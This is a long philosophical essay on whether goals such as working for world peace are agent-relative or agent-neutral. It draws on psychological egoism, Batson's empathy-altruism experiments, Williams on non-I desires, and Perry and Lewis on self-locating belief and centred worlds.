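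### Lerm's two senses

Some of the disagreement may be verbal. Lerm (2013), in *The agent-relative/agent-neutral distinction*, argues that philosophers use the terms in two senses, one about whether reasons are dependent or independent and the other about whether they are heterogeneous or homogeneous. On this account, utilitarian reasons are agent-neutral in the first sense because they are independent, and agent-relative in the second because they are heterogeneous. Reasons in a neo-Kantian theory are dependent and homogeneous, so the labels are reversed.

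On a natural reading, a utilitarian's reasons are independent because happiness matters whatever the agent is like, and heterogeneous because people in different situations have reason to do different things. The neo-Kantian's reasons depend on each agent's rational will, but rational wills are alike, so everyone has the same reasons. Anna's reasons are clearly heterogeneous, since she should phone and Dirk should write a cheque. This is Parfit's point about causal situations again, and accepting it implies nothing about what Anna and Dirk want. Whether a goal must depend on its holder, in Lerm's other sense, is a question about where values come from.

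### Whose expectations?

What Anna should do also depends on what she expects, which is the source of Ridge's puzzle about maximizing expected happiness. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. The probabilities have to be somebody's, normally the agent's own.

Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, thinks that much more follows from this than Ridge's puzzle suggests. In his example, aliens are about to destroy the world and Lois Lane's phone has enough battery for one call. She can call Superman or her colleague Clark Kent, and she doesn't know that they are the same man. She values Superman's arrival at 10 and Clark's at 1, and is 99 per cent sure that whoever she calls will be the one who comes. For her, calling Superman has an expected value of 9.91 and calling Clark 1.09, although the same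 man would come either way. Howard infers that the outcomes in such a calculation are outcomes *as the agent thinks of them*, and that in this sense they are already agent-relative.

Howard then applies this to thoughts about oneself. Hans, Franz and Jens can each kill one person to stop the other two from killing. "I kill", as Franz thinks it, is an outcome that only Franz can have in mind. Suppose all such first-person killings rank below any outcome in which two other people kill. Then none of the three may kill, even though they all use the same ranking and no outcome is good merely relative to somebody. Howard compares them to two diners, one with a menu of soups and the other with a menu of sandwiches, who order different things without disagreeing about what is good.

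If this works, a theory on which all value is neutral can still give people different aims. That doesn't support the suspicion about Anna, because Howard needs two assumptions to get there, and only the second gives anyone a special concern with herself. The first is that people evaluate outcomes as they think of them. The second is that "I kill" is worse than the same killing thought of in the third person, a ranking that Howard says he has shown to be consistent but has not yet justified. Anna accepts the first, as everyone who acts on incomplete information must, but it makes no difference to her whether she thinks of the person who ends the war as "I" or as "that woman on the news". Someone who ranks "I fight" below everything else has Emil's goal, even if the ranking is the same for everyone.

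Anna's goal concerns what happens, so it doesn't require an ideal reasoner's expectations. If she backs the treaty with the highest expected value and it collapses in a month, she has chosen well but has not got what she wanted. *Whose expected value?*, a forum post about how effective altruists reason, discusses using an ideal reasoner's expectations to remove the agent from the calculation. It also raises the worry, which it attributes to Joe Carlsmith, that there is probably no single privileged way to idealize a person's reflection. If so, one would still have to choose whose idealized expectations to use.

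### Two mediators

Suppose a government and a rebel army will accept only one person to lead their peace talks, and two mediators are available. The talks have a 60 per cent chance of ending the war if the first leads them and an 80 per cent chance if the second does. The organizers have offered the job to the first mediator, who knows these figures and can take it or step aside.

| The first mediator's choice | Chance of peace | Chance that she is the one who brings peace |
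|---|---|---|
| Lead the talks | 60% | 60% |
| Step aside | 80% | 0% |

If Anna is the first mediator, she steps aside because she is interested in the middle column. If Clara is the first mediator, she takes the job because she is interested in the last column. Each can perform only her own actions, and both have the same two options with the same probabilities. If having to act made every goal about the agent's own achievement, Anna's decision would be a mistake.

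Most real mediators are probably a mixture of the two. If peace is worth 1 to a mediator whoever brings it about, and bringing it about herself is worth an extra *w*, then leading is worth 0.6 × (1 + *w*) to her and stepping aside is worth 0.8. She will lead if *w* is greater than one third, so stepping aside shows only that she cares less than a third as much about her own role as about peace. If her rival's chance were 61 per cent, she would lead with a *w* of just over one sixtieth. Her behaviour when her rival is only very slightly better is therefore better evidence of whether she wants only peace.

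Two people who want the same thing may still disagree about who should act. If each mediator believes that she is the one with the 80 per cent chance, both may want only peace and still compete for the job. Good evidence about their records would end that competition, but two Claras could agree on every figure and still compete.

The example so far does not refute a more careful version of the original argument. Someone might say that Anna's goal is that *she do whatever best promotes peace*, which in this case is to step aside. This goal mentions her, yet she would make the same choices under it as under the goal of peace, so her choices cannot show which of the two she has.

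An agent's hopes can show whether her goal is about herself. Suppose Anna wakes up in hospital, confused, and can't remember which of two things is true. Either the war ended last week while she was unconscious, or it is still going on and she is about to fly to the talks, where she will do everything a person in her position could do. If her goal is that she do whatever best promotes peace, the second is at least as good as the first, since she will do her part perfectly. If her goal is peace, she hopes that the war is over. Anyone who would hope for the second has a goal that is at least partly about her own role, and most people who want peace would be ashamed to discover that about themselves.

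### Moral self-indulgence

That shame resembles a charge that Bernard Williams examined in *Utilitarianism and Moral Self-Indulgence* (1976). Williams had earlier invented the case of Jim, a traveller who comes upon a captain about to have twenty captives shot. The captain offers to free the other nineteen if Jim shoots one. If Jim refuses, a utilitarian may suspect that he cares more about keeping his hands clean than about nineteen lives.

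Williams thought that the charge of moral self-indulgence can be just, but that a refusal doesn't prove it. A person is morally self-indulgent when he cares less about other people than about himself as someone who cares about them. Jim might refuse for that reason, but he might also refuse because he can't bring himself to shoot a man who has done nothing, with no thought for his own purity. The charge can also apply to someone who does the most useful thing available while chiefly enjoying the picture of himself as a person who faces hard choices.

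The mediators show how this vice differs from agent-relativity. Clara's goal is agent-relative, and if she takes the job for the glory, she is probably self-indulgent as well. Emil's goal is also agent-relative, but if he refuses to fight out of horror at what a bullet does to someone, he is thinking about the person he would shoot. Anna could be self-indulgent too. She might step aside because she likes to think of herself as a woman who steps aside, and be a little disappointed if the better mediator got the job before anyone offered it to her.

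Williams's diagnosis also counts against the argument from action. He describes a distortion in which an added concern with oneself as the one who helps replaces concern for other people. If every goal that people act on were already about their own agency, there would be nothing for that added concern to replace, and his criticism would apply to everyone or to no one.

### Intentions that refer to themselves

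One part of acting, the intention, may unavoidably involve self-reference. Gilbert Harman, in *Practical Reasoning* (1976), and John Searle, in *Intentionality* (1983), argued that intentions refer to themselves. On their view, to intend to do something is to intend to do it as a result of that very intention. Suppose Anna intends to phone the minister tonight, forgets, and then sits on her phone, which happens to dial his number. She has phoned him, but she has not carried out her intention. Harman and Searle can explain why, because on their view she intended to phone him as a result of her intention, and it played no part in the call.

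Other philosophers, including Alfred Mele, doubt that the self-reference belongs in the content of the intention. Perhaps Anna intended only to phone the minister, and the requirement that her intention produce the call is part of what carrying out an intention means. Similarly, a promise to pay ten pounds need not mention itself, even though a person keeps it only by paying what she promised. Small children and dogs also seem to intend things, though they probably have no thoughts about their intentions. Searle answers that an intention need not describe itself, and that it refers to itself only in the sense that its success depends on what it causes.

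Self-reference also explains less than it first appears to. In an example from Roderick Chisholm, a man who intends to kill his uncle is so agitated by the plan that he drives badly and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The man's intention caused the killing, but he did not carry out the intention. Harman and Searle must therefore add that the intention has to cause the act in the right way, and a critic can add the same condition without claiming that the intention is part of its own content.

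If Harman and Searle are right, Anna's intention refers to itself and, since it is an intention that *she* phone, to her. Her goal can still refer to neither. If the minister signs the treaty while she is looking for his number, her goal is achieved even though she never carries out the intention. If she reaches him and he hangs up, she has carried out the intention but made no progress toward her goal. Searle gave a similar account of perception, on which a visual experience of a fire is accurate only if the fire causes that very experience. Even on that account, the person sees the fire rather than the experience.

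If Anna is the only mediator available for a while, she may even intend to bring about peace herself, and that intention would fail if somebody else ended the war. But she formed it only because leading the talks looked like the best way to get peace. When she hears of a colleague with an 80 per cent chance of success, she can drop the intention and keep the goal. Clara can't, because her goal is to bring about peace herself.

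## Are unselfish goals pursued for one's own satisfaction?

Suppose Anna has been working for peace, and a stranger ends the last war while she is asleep. When she reads the news, she is happier than she has been for years, though she had no part in ending the war. A cynical friend tells her that she must have been working for her own satisfaction all along, because the desire for peace was hers and peace satisfies her.

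The friend is a psychological egoist. Feinberg (1978), in *Psychological Egoism*, defines this as the view that people can desire nothing as an end in itself except their own self-interest. The friend can accept that Anna wants peace, and even that she wants strangers to be happy, but only as a means to something for herself. This is a claim about people's actual motives, unlike ethical egoism, which is about what people ought to pursue. In the most common version, which Feinberg states in Broad's words, everyone's only ultimate desire is to have pleasant experiences and avoid unpleasant ones. The National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) describes egoism as the orthodox answer in Western thought and quotes La Rochefoucauld, who thought that even the most disinterested love is a bargain from which self-love expects a profit.

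Egoism is a stronger claim than the view that people are generally selfish. Moran (2025), in *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons*, quotes a passage that describes people as naturally selfish, with "a very small number of apparent exceptions". Someone who believes that can still count Anna among the exceptions, but an egoist can't, because he thinks nobody can be unselfish. If he is right, every goal rests on one whose content is [x is satisfied], and by Parfit's test there are as many ultimate aims as there are people.

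### Whose desire it is and what it is for

The friend argues that because the desire is Anna's, she is seeking something for herself. Feinberg replies that every voluntary act comes from the agent's own motives by definition, so we can't infer from this what those motives are like. Whether a motive is selfish depends on what it aims at, not on whose it is. In McNaughton and Rawling's notation, Anna's having the desire accounts only for the x outside the brackets, but the egoist needs an x inside them.

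The argument also depends on two senses of "satisfaction". A desire is satisfied when the thing desired comes about, much as a condition in a contract is satisfied, while a person is satisfied when she feels content. If peace comes, Anna's desire is satisfied in the first sense, which means only that peace has come. Feinberg points out that people who get what they wanted often don't feel content. Even if contentment always followed, it might not be what Anna was after. He borrows William James's comparison to an ocean liner, which burns coal on every crossing even though burning coal is not the purpose of the voyage.

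Some egoists avoid these objections by defining self-interest as the satisfaction of all of a person's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others. On this definition he acts in his own interest, since he does what he most wants. But the definition makes egoism trivially true. Egoism also no longer undermines Anna's goal, because her "self-interest" now includes peace between strangers she will never meet.

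### Butler's stone

The English bishop Joseph Butler answered the argument from satisfaction in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726). He distinguishes self-love, a general desire for one's own happiness, from particular affections for external things, such as food, honour or an enemy's ruin. He argues that people enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone only because they have an appetite for food and not for stones. Happiness consists in getting what one's particular affections are for, so someone who had only self-love could never be happy. If Anna had cared only about her own happiness, the end of the war would have given her no pleasure.

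Butler knew the argument from ownership too. He granted that love of one's neighbour is as much one's own as self-love is, and that the pleasure it brings is also one's own. If that made it self-love, all action would come from self-love. But people would still need to distinguish a man who coolly calculates his own advantage from one who brings certain ruin on himself for the sake of friendship or revenge. Butler included revenge deliberately, because he did not think benevolence was specially disinterested. Ambition and hatred also aim at something other than one's own happiness.

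Feinberg imagines a man, Jones, who has no interest in knowledge, nature, art, sport, conversation or other people's misery, and who wants only to be happy. Jones will almost certainly be miserable. Since some people are happy, Feinberg infers that they want things other than happiness. He also argues that the claim that people desire only satisfaction leads to an infinite regress. Satisfaction must be the satisfaction of some desire, but if people desire only satisfaction, that desire must itself be a desire for satisfaction, and so on without end.

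Feinberg's best-known example is a story about Abraham Lincoln, which may not be true. Lincoln told a fellow passenger on a coach that all good deeds are selfish. He then stopped the coach to rescue some piglets from a slough, because their mother was making a terrible noise. When his companion asked where the selfishness was, Lincoln replied that he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them there. Feinberg answers that rescuing the piglets could give Lincoln peace of mind only if he already cared what happened to them.

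### What Butler's argument leaves open

Butler's argument works against the view that people want only pleasure, but not against other kinds of egoism. A hungry woman desires food rather than pleasure, but she wants the food for herself. Similarly, Anna may work for peace because she wants to be admired or to think well of herself. Her pleasure would then come from satisfying a desire for something other than pleasure, as Butler says, but the desire would still be about her.

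The desire behind a satisfaction also doesn't have to be an ultimate one. A commuter is pleased to see her bus, though she wants it to come only so that she can get home. Anna's pleasure at the treaty shows that she wanted peace, but not that she wanted it for its own sake. Feinberg's regress shows that the reasons behind her desire can't consist entirely of satisfaction. They could still end in bodily pleasure or relief from distress, which don't seem to require an earlier desire, since a warm bath can be pleasant to someone who had not wanted one. Feinberg relies on examples to counter the view that people always seek pleasant sensations. It is hard to believe, for instance, that the Christian martyrs went to the lions for their own pleasure.

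Lincoln's story is less conclusive than Feinberg thinks, for the same reason. A car alarm can distress people who care nothing about the car. If the sow's noise distressed Lincoln only in that way, he could have got the quiet he wanted by letting the coach drive on. But he expected to be troubled all day, long after he was out of earshot, which is harder to explain unless he cared about the animals. Alternatively, he might have expected to feel guilty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds to the same explanation of the soldier's sacrifice by arguing that guilt may presuppose a desire to do what is right, which is not a desire about oneself.

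### Desires that mention "I"

In "Egoism and Altruism", an essay in *Problems of the Self*, Williams examines the content of desires, since he thinks philosophers have exposed the confusion between desire and pleasure often enough. He writes every want in the form "I want that *p*", where *p* is the state of affairs that would satisfy it. An I-desire is one whose *p* has to contain "I" or a related word such as "my". Any other desire is a non-I desire.

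The wording of a desire is not enough to show whether the person who has it is an egoist. An egoist may want Smith to pay money into the bank, which is a non-I desire, but only because he wants to receive the money himself. Williams says that one desire depends on another if it would go away once the other went away or was satisfied another way. If the egoist got his money from Jones, he would stop caring what Smith did. A *basically* non-I desire is one that doesn't depend on an I-desire.

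Conversely, an I-desire can depend on a desire that does not refer to oneself. Wanting to help someone is an I-desire, because it is the desire that *I* help, but it may depend on the desire that the person be helped, by anyone. Anna's wish to lead the peace talks depends on her wish for peace, while Clara's does not depend on any such impersonal desire.

This fills a gap in the bracket test. An egoist can agree that the brackets around Anna's goal contain no x and still maintain that she has it only for the sake of another goal, whose brackets do contain x. The test of his claim is what would make her stop wanting peace. If she would stop wanting it as soon as she got a prize or a clear conscience in some other way, he is right about her.

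Williams claims only that basically non-I desires are possible, and he says that finding out how common or pure they are is as hard as it seems. He suspects that some people resist the idea because they assume all such desires would be noble, and his examples are meant to remove that impression. Someone may want a sideboard kept polished or an ugly building pulled down. A madman who doesn't believe in life after death may leave money for a chimpanzees' tea party in the cathedral, because it would be such a striking event. Pure malice is also a non-I desire if a person wants someone else harmed whether or not he himself helps cause it or ever hears of it.

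Williams also answers two arguments that every desire is really an I-desire. One is that anybody who wants something to be so must also want to *know* that it is so. Williams imagines an old rationalist whose daughter wants to become a nun. He wants her to have what she wants but can't bear the thought of her as a nun, so he wants her to become one without his knowing. Even when people do want to know, they may want to know only because they care about the thing itself.

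The other argument is that a person can't distinguish something's being true from her believing it, and so can't want one rather than the other. This has some plausibility for beliefs about the present but none for the future. Williams imagines a manipulator who offers a choice, which for Anna might be the following:

| | What will happen | What Anna will believe, starting a few minutes from now |
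|---|---|---|
| First option | The war ends next year | The war will go on |
| Second option | The war goes on | The war will end next year |

Anna should take the second option if she is working for her own satisfaction, and the first if she wants peace. Williams says that if she wants peace, no conceptual manoeuvre could persuade her to take the second. The egoist might reply that she takes the first to avoid feeling guilty. But if she took the second, the guilt would last only a few minutes, until the manipulator changed her beliefs, and she would then be content for a year or more. The egoist would have to add that Anna is bad at looking after her own interests.

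### A peace that comes after her death

Now suppose Anna is eighty-five and has a few months to live. She spends them working on a disarmament treaty whose last stage is forty years away, and she doesn't believe in an afterlife. She won't be alive to feel satisfied when the treaty succeeds.

Following Williams, we can ask someone who wants peace to compare two worlds that she is no longer in, as similar as possible except that peace comes in only one of them. If her desire for peace is basically non-I, she prefers the world where peace comes. That peace doesn't include her, and it can be described without mentioning that she once wanted it.

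An egoist could suggest that Anna works on the treaty for a reward she gets before she dies, the enjoyment of imagining the last missiles being scrapped. Williams accepts that people like to think about getting what they want, but denies that thinking about it is therefore what they want. Butler's point about the stone also applies, since the thought of scrapped missiles is pleasant only to someone who would like them scrapped. And if Anna wanted only the enjoyment, a nurse's false but cheerful reports from the negotiations would serve her as well as a treaty.

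Perhaps Anna half imagines that she will be there to see the treaty succeed. Williams admits that a vivid fantasy can bring a non-I desire close to the I-desire to be a witness. But she can remind herself that she won't be there and still want it to succeed.

Fame is a better candidate, because it can outlast the person who wants it. Herostratus burned down the temple of Artemis at Ephesus to be remembered. Williams counts this as a peculiar sort of I-desire, since Herostratus wanted a future in which people mentioned him. If Anna wants people to speak of the Anna Treaty after she dies, her goal refers to her even though she won't be alive when it is achieved. So not all posthumous goals are impersonal. To find out whether Anna's is, we would have to ask whether she would work as hard if the negotiators' names were to stay secret forever.

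Anna's preference for the peaceful world doesn't commit her to any view about value. Williams stresses that a person can have such a preference without thinking that the outcome is impersonally good or that other people should want it too. The madman presumably doesn't think that everyone has a reason to arrange chimpanzees' tea parties. So a goal can be agent-neutral even if its holder has never considered whether anything has agent-neutral value.

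### Elaine and the electric shocks

One argument for egoism is that people often deceive themselves about their motives, so they may be deceiving themselves whenever they think they are being unselfish. Feinberg found no logical mistake in this argument, but he said that such a sweeping claim needs a great deal of evidence and that nobody had that evidence in 1978.

Three years later the psychologist C. Daniel Batson and his colleagues published experiments on the question in *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981). Forty-four female students watched another young woman, "Elaine", apparently receive electric shocks, and then had a chance to take the remaining shocks in her place. The experimenters varied how much empathy the students felt by telling them that Elaine's values and interests were either like their own or unlike them. They also varied how easily the students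 could avoid watching her suffer. Some expected to watch only two of the ten rounds, so they could refuse to help and see no more. The others would have to watch to the end if they refused.

The experiment separates two goals that would normally lead to the same behaviour. A student who wants to stop feeling upset can achieve that by leaving, if leaving is easy. A student who wants Elaine's suffering to stop can't, because Elaine will go on getting shocks after she has gone. The percentages who offered to trade places were as follows:

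| | Easy escape | Hard escape |
|---|---|---|
| Low empathy | 18% | 64% |
| High empathy | 91% | 82% |

When empathy was low, most students left if they could and helped if they couldn't, as one would expect if they mainly wanted to end their own discomfort. When empathy was high, nearly all of them helped even though they could easily have left. With only eleven students in each group, the difference between 91 and 82 per cent is one person, while the difference between 18 and 91 per cent is eight. According to In-Mind's *Altruism*, researchers have used the same logic in more than half a dozen experiments and consistently found that people with little empathic concern help less when escape is easy.

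Batson in effect applied Williams's test of dependence. If the students wanted Elaine's shocks to stop only because they wanted to feel better, the wish to help should have gone away once they could feel better by leaving, but among the students with high empathy it didn't. In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) state the resulting hypothesis that empathy produces a motive whose ultimate goal is to benefit the other person, not oneself.

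An egoist can object that leaving the room isn't a real escape, because an empathic person will go on thinking about Elaine. Later experimenters therefore varied how easily people could expect to forget the victim, and those with more empathy still helped more, even when they could expect to forget easily. But the students might also have been trying to avoid guilt or disapproval, which neither kind of escape removes. Batson and his colleagues published evidence against both of these explanations, and against explanations based on shame, sadness and the wish to share in the victim's relief.

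### Seeing oneself in the other person

In 1997 Cialdini, Brown and colleagues, in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship*, objected to ruling out selfish motives one at a time in different situations. If one experiment rules out guilt and another rules out sadness, people may still have helped out of sadness in the first and guilt in the second. They also proposed a new explanation, that people who feel close to someone or take her point of view come to see part of themselves in her. If so, their help is partly directed at themselves and isn't selfless.

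To test this, they asked psychology students to think of a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative, and to imagine that this person had just been evicted. The students chose how much help they would give, from none to letting the person live with them rent-free. They also rated their empathic concern, their own distress and sadness, and their "oneness" with the person. For oneness, they picked one of seven pairs of circles, which overlapped to different degrees, to represent the relationship, and rated how far they would use the word "we" to describe it.

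Empathic concern predicted how much help the students would offer, but its effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for oneness. The same happened in two further studies. The last two columns below show the share of variation in helping that each factor explained and the other measures did not.

| Study | Situation | Oneness | Empathic concern |
|---|---|---|---|
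| First (90 students) | Eviction | 30% | 0.36% |
| Second (74 students) | Death of a parent with two children | 10.4% | 1.4% |
| Third (263 students in all) | Needing to make a phone call | 7.7% | 0.8% |
| | Eviction | 14% | 0.7% |
| | Death of a parent with two children | 13.5% | 0.9% |

The pattern is very consistent, but it is weaker evidence about motives than it appears from the table. The students said what they would do for someone in an imaginary situation, while Batson's students had agreed to take shocks they believed were real. Asking people whether they would say "we" of themselves and a sister may also mostly measure closeness. People feel they owe more to a sister than to someone they recognise from class, and they would presumably offer her the spare room for that reason even if they had no sense of merging with her.

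Batson had already agreed that his hypothesis requires a clear distinction between self and other, but he and Shaw doubted that self and other ever merge, except perhaps in mystical states. Batson and his colleagues answered Cialdini's group in the same journal that year with new experiments, in which merging did not explain why people with more empathy helped more.

Even if Cialdini's group were right about what makes people help, it would not follow that helpers are trying to benefit themselves. The group says that only people's *concepts* of themselves and others merge. A student who offers his evicted friend a room presumably knows which of them has nowhere to live, and his goal is met if the friend is housed. His sense of oneness may explain why he has that goal without being part of what he wants. The group also suggests, on evolutionary grounds, that helping people who probably share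 one's genes can be selfish, because it preserves copies of those genes. But this too is about where a motive comes from, and a mother who wants her son to recover need not want anything for her genes.

The selfish interpretation is especially strained in the second study. The person the students had described was dead and could not benefit from the help, which would go to that person's children. If the students rated their oneness with the parent, as the design implies, those ratings predicted what they would do for somebody else.

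Perhaps the students instead wanted to help *their own* friends and relatives, and would have done much less for other people's. Their goals would then be agent-relative, like Beatriz's, and the students would be self-referential altruists of Broad's kind rather than egoists. The three studies don't distinguish such altruism from a wish to benefit oneself.

Batson's experiments are also limited as evidence about the desire for world peace. Empathic concern is for someone in need, and Elaine was one person whom the students could see. The desire that Elaine's shocks stop is only about Elaine and may be entirely unselfish, but somebody can have it without caring about distant wars. Williams thought that no purely rational process could require a person to move from I-desires to concern for someone else, or from concern for one person to concern for people in general. He also thought that the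 first move makes the bigger difference, because a person who has made it already acts on the thought that somebody needs help, rather than on a thought about herself. Anna's concern extends to far more people than a student's concern for Elaine, but on his view it has the same structure.

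## Is wanting peace the same as wanting to live in a peaceful world?

In the everyday sense, wanting peace is different from wanting to live in a peaceful world. At eighty-five, Anna works for a peace she won't live to see, while someone else may want a quiet life for herself and not mind if war breaks out after she dies. But the philosopher David Lewis proposed that every desire is a desire to have some property oneself. On his theory, to want peace is to want to inhabit a peaceful world, so Anna's goal does seem to refer to her. Lewis arrived at the theory by thinking about beliefs that people can't express without the word "I".

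### A trail of sugar

The best-known example of these beliefs comes from *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (Perry, 1979). Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker each time round, but Perry never caught up with anyone. Finally he realised that he was the shopper, and he stopped and rearranged the sack in his own cart.

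Perry had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He then came to believe "I am making a mess", and that belief is hard to state without the "I". Coming to believe that John Perry was making a mess would explain why he stopped only if he also believed that he was John Perry. A man who thought he was de Gaulle would have stopped on learning that de Gaulle was making a mess. Perry calls "I" an essential indexical because, if we replace it with another term for the same person, we can no longer explain what he did unless we bring the "I" back in somewhere else.

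The word "I" does not seem to be short for a description the speaker has in mind, such as "the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi". Perry would act on a belief about that philosopher only if he thought he was that philosopher. And if he had forgotten that he had shaved and gone to a different store, his belief about the bearded philosopher in the Safeway would be false, while his belief that he was making a mess would still be true.

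"Now" and "here" work the same way. A professor who knows a meeting starts at noon sits still until he realises it starts *now*. Two lost campers can accept every sentence in the same guidebook and still disagree about which lake they are beside.

In the supermarket only Perry's belief changed. He presumably already wanted the mess to stop before he knew he was making it, and he wanted the same thing afterwards. He had to think "I am making the mess" to act on that desire, but the desire itself could have been as impersonal as Anna's. Other desires do seem to refer to the person who has them. Perry's lost hiker wants to get out of the wilderness himself, and his desire would not be satisfied if some other hiker found the way out.

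### Two gods on two mountains

Until the late 1970s, Lewis thought that people believe and desire propositions, which he took to be sets of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could be, including the past and future. On this view, to believe that it rained yesterday is to believe that one's own world is among those where it rained yesterday. Lewis (1979) gave up this view in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* because of cases like Perry's, and he added a purer case of his own.

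Lewis imagines two gods who know exactly which world they inhabit, and so know every proposition that is true there. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis suggests that they may see every part of their world equally well and so can't tell where they are looking from. If the manna-thrower found out that he was on the tallest mountain, he would learn something, but not a new proposition, because he already knew all the true ones.

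One could object that there is a proposition the god doesn't know. There might be a second world exactly like the first except that the two gods have changed places, and perhaps he can't tell which of these worlds is his. Lewis answers that even if the god knows he is in the first world, that world still has two mountains, and for all he knows he lives on either.

Lewis therefore proposed that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. When the god finds out where he is, he ascribes to himself the property of living on the tallest mountain. Turner (2009), in *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, calls this the property theory and notes that Roderick Chisholm developed a version of it at about the same time.

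The theory also has to cover beliefs that don't seem to be about oneself, such as the belief that a certain glue dissolves in acetone. Lewis matches each proposition with the property of inhabiting a world where that proposition is true. Someone who believes that the glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to herself the property of inhabiting a world where it does. The match is one to one, and Lewis says that nothing is lost or added in the conversion. He wanted to treat all beliefs alike because beliefs and desires together cause behaviour, and it is easier to describe how they combine if they all have the same kind of object.

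### The crusader and the snob

Lewis also applied the theory to desires. Wanting to be healthy, or to visit Swindon, is wanting to have a property that some people have and others don't. Wanting the glue to dissolve in acetone is wanting to inhabit a world where it does.

The two gods again show why we need properties. Suppose they find their world very good and want to inhabit exactly that world. Their desire already picks out a single world, but neither cares which of the two gods he is. If one of them also wanted to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would want something more, although there would be no further proposition for him to want.

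Lewis compared a saintly crusader, who would like to live in a world without avoidable misery, to a snob, who would like to live in a better part of town. Both want to be somewhere nice, the crusader among possible worlds and the snob in ordinary space. Lewis hoped this would make people think better of the snob rather than worse of the crusader. Anna is plainly a crusader, so a critic could use the comparison to argue that she too wants to live somewhere nice.

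Lewis's theory describes Anna's desire for peace as a desire to inhabit a peaceful world, but the critic would be reading too much into this wording by concluding that the desire is about Anna. By the same reasoning, a chemist's belief that glue dissolves in acetone would be about the chemist. Every attitude has this form in Lewis's theory, including Clara's ambition to be the peacemaker, so the form can't be what makes a goal agent-relative.

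Perry had proposed that a belief has two objects, one of which is a person paired with a property. Lewis admitted that this worked as well as his own scheme, though he thought it was more complicated. He also pointed out that it can extend to beliefs about no one in particular if the number of individuals is allowed to be zero. Anna's goal therefore needs no person in Perry's scheme, but it has one in Lewis's. If both schemes describe her equally well, the person appears in Lewis's version only because of his notation.

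### Values for people in worlds

To find out which goals really are about their holders, we need a way to distinguish Anna from the snob within Lewis's theory. Lewis adapted a device that W. V. Quine had considered in discussing a cat chased by a dog. The cat wants to be on a roof. But some possible worlds contain two very similar cats, one on a roof and one in the dog's jaws, and it isn't clear whether the chased cat wants a world like that. Quine's device was to mark a point in each world. The cat wants the worlds marked at a cat on a roof and fears those marked at a cat in a dog's jaws. Lewis preferred to mark an inhabitant instead of a point. A world with a marked inhabitant is called a centred world, and that inhabitant is its centre.

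We can describe a goal by a function U(w, c), the value of being person c in world w by the standard of that goal. The table compares two people in two worlds. In the peaceful world, Anna has the dangerous job of clearing old landmines, and Dirk is safe at home. In the warring world, Anna is safe in a neutral country, and Dirk lives in a city under bombardment. A 1 means that the goal succeeds and a 0 that it fails.

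| World | Centre | World peace | One's own safety | Anna's safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful | Anna | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Peaceful | Dirk | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Warring | Anna | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Warring | Dirk | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Within each world, peaceful or warring, the goal of world peace has the same value at both centres, but the goal of one's own safety does not. This suggests a constancy test, by which a goal is agent-neutral if, within any world w, U(w, c) is the same for every person c. The test amounts to Lewis's condition for a property to match a proposition, that in any world either all the inhabitants have the property or none do.

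Here the test gives the same results as Parfit's. If Anna and Dirk both want world peace, they both prefer the peaceful world. If each wants their own safety, Anna prefers the warring world and Dirk the peaceful one. Beatriz's goal is relative because its value in a given world is the same for all Colombians but can differ between Colombians and Sudanese. Clara's and Emil's goals are also relative.

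The goal passes the test when a name replaces the pronoun, as in the last column. Dirk's goal of peace in Colombia would also pass.

Anna wants the world to be peaceful. The critic might now propose that she wants *that Anna inhabit a peaceful world*, but that is a different goal, and Lewis wouldn't describe hers that way either. The two goals differ in a peaceful world where Anna was never born. The critic's goal isn't met there, since she doesn't inhabit that world, but the function for world peace gives it the value 1 at every centre. If Anna would accept never having existed in exchange for there never having been a war, she has the goal of world peace and not the one the critic proposes.

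If a desire passes the constancy test, everyone who has it shares an aim. People can also share a desire that fails the test without coming into conflict. Suppose both of Lewis's gods wanted exactly the world they have, and also wanted to be on the tallest mountain. They would still rank the possible worlds in the same order, with theirs at the top, so they would not conflict. The extra desire would only give one centre of that world a higher value than the other. It is still a desire about oneself, because each god would be pleased or disappointed to learn which god he was. Anna's desire for peace gives her nothing to hope for from learning who she is.

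### Not knowing who one is

Lewis thought that decision theory hardly changes if we attach probabilities and values to centred worlds instead of worlds. If a goal passes the constancy test, we can write its value as V(w), without the c, and the expected value of an act becomes

Σ P(w, given the act) × V(w)

where the sum runs over possible worlds. Who the agent is has dropped out of the values. It hasn't dropped out of the probabilities, and another of Lewis's cases shows why.

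Lewis borrows from Perry the example of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a library. Lingens has worked out that he is either on an upper floor at Stanford, where the way out is down, or on a lower floor of Harvard's Widener Library, where the way out is up. He knows there is a lost amnesiac in each. If both go down, the one at Stanford gets out and the one at Widener doesn't, so the same world is good or bad for Lingens depending on which amnesiac he is.

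Now suppose Anna is one of the two amnesiacs and thinks it 70 per cent likely that she is at Stanford. Either of them will get a peace treaty signed if she gets out. The other amnesiac has a 50 per cent chance of getting out whatever Anna does.

| Anna's choice | Chance that she gets out | Chance of the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Go down | 70% | 85% |
| Go up | 30% | 65% |

The treaty fails only if both women stay lost, so Anna should go down, which leaves a 15 per cent chance of failure (0.3 × 0.5), while going up leaves 35 per cent. To work this out she needs an opinion about where she herself is, just as Perry needed one about whose sugar it was. But if the other woman gets out and Anna doesn't, Anna's goal is still fully achieved, whereas Lingens's goal of finding his own way out would not be achieved if only someone else got out.

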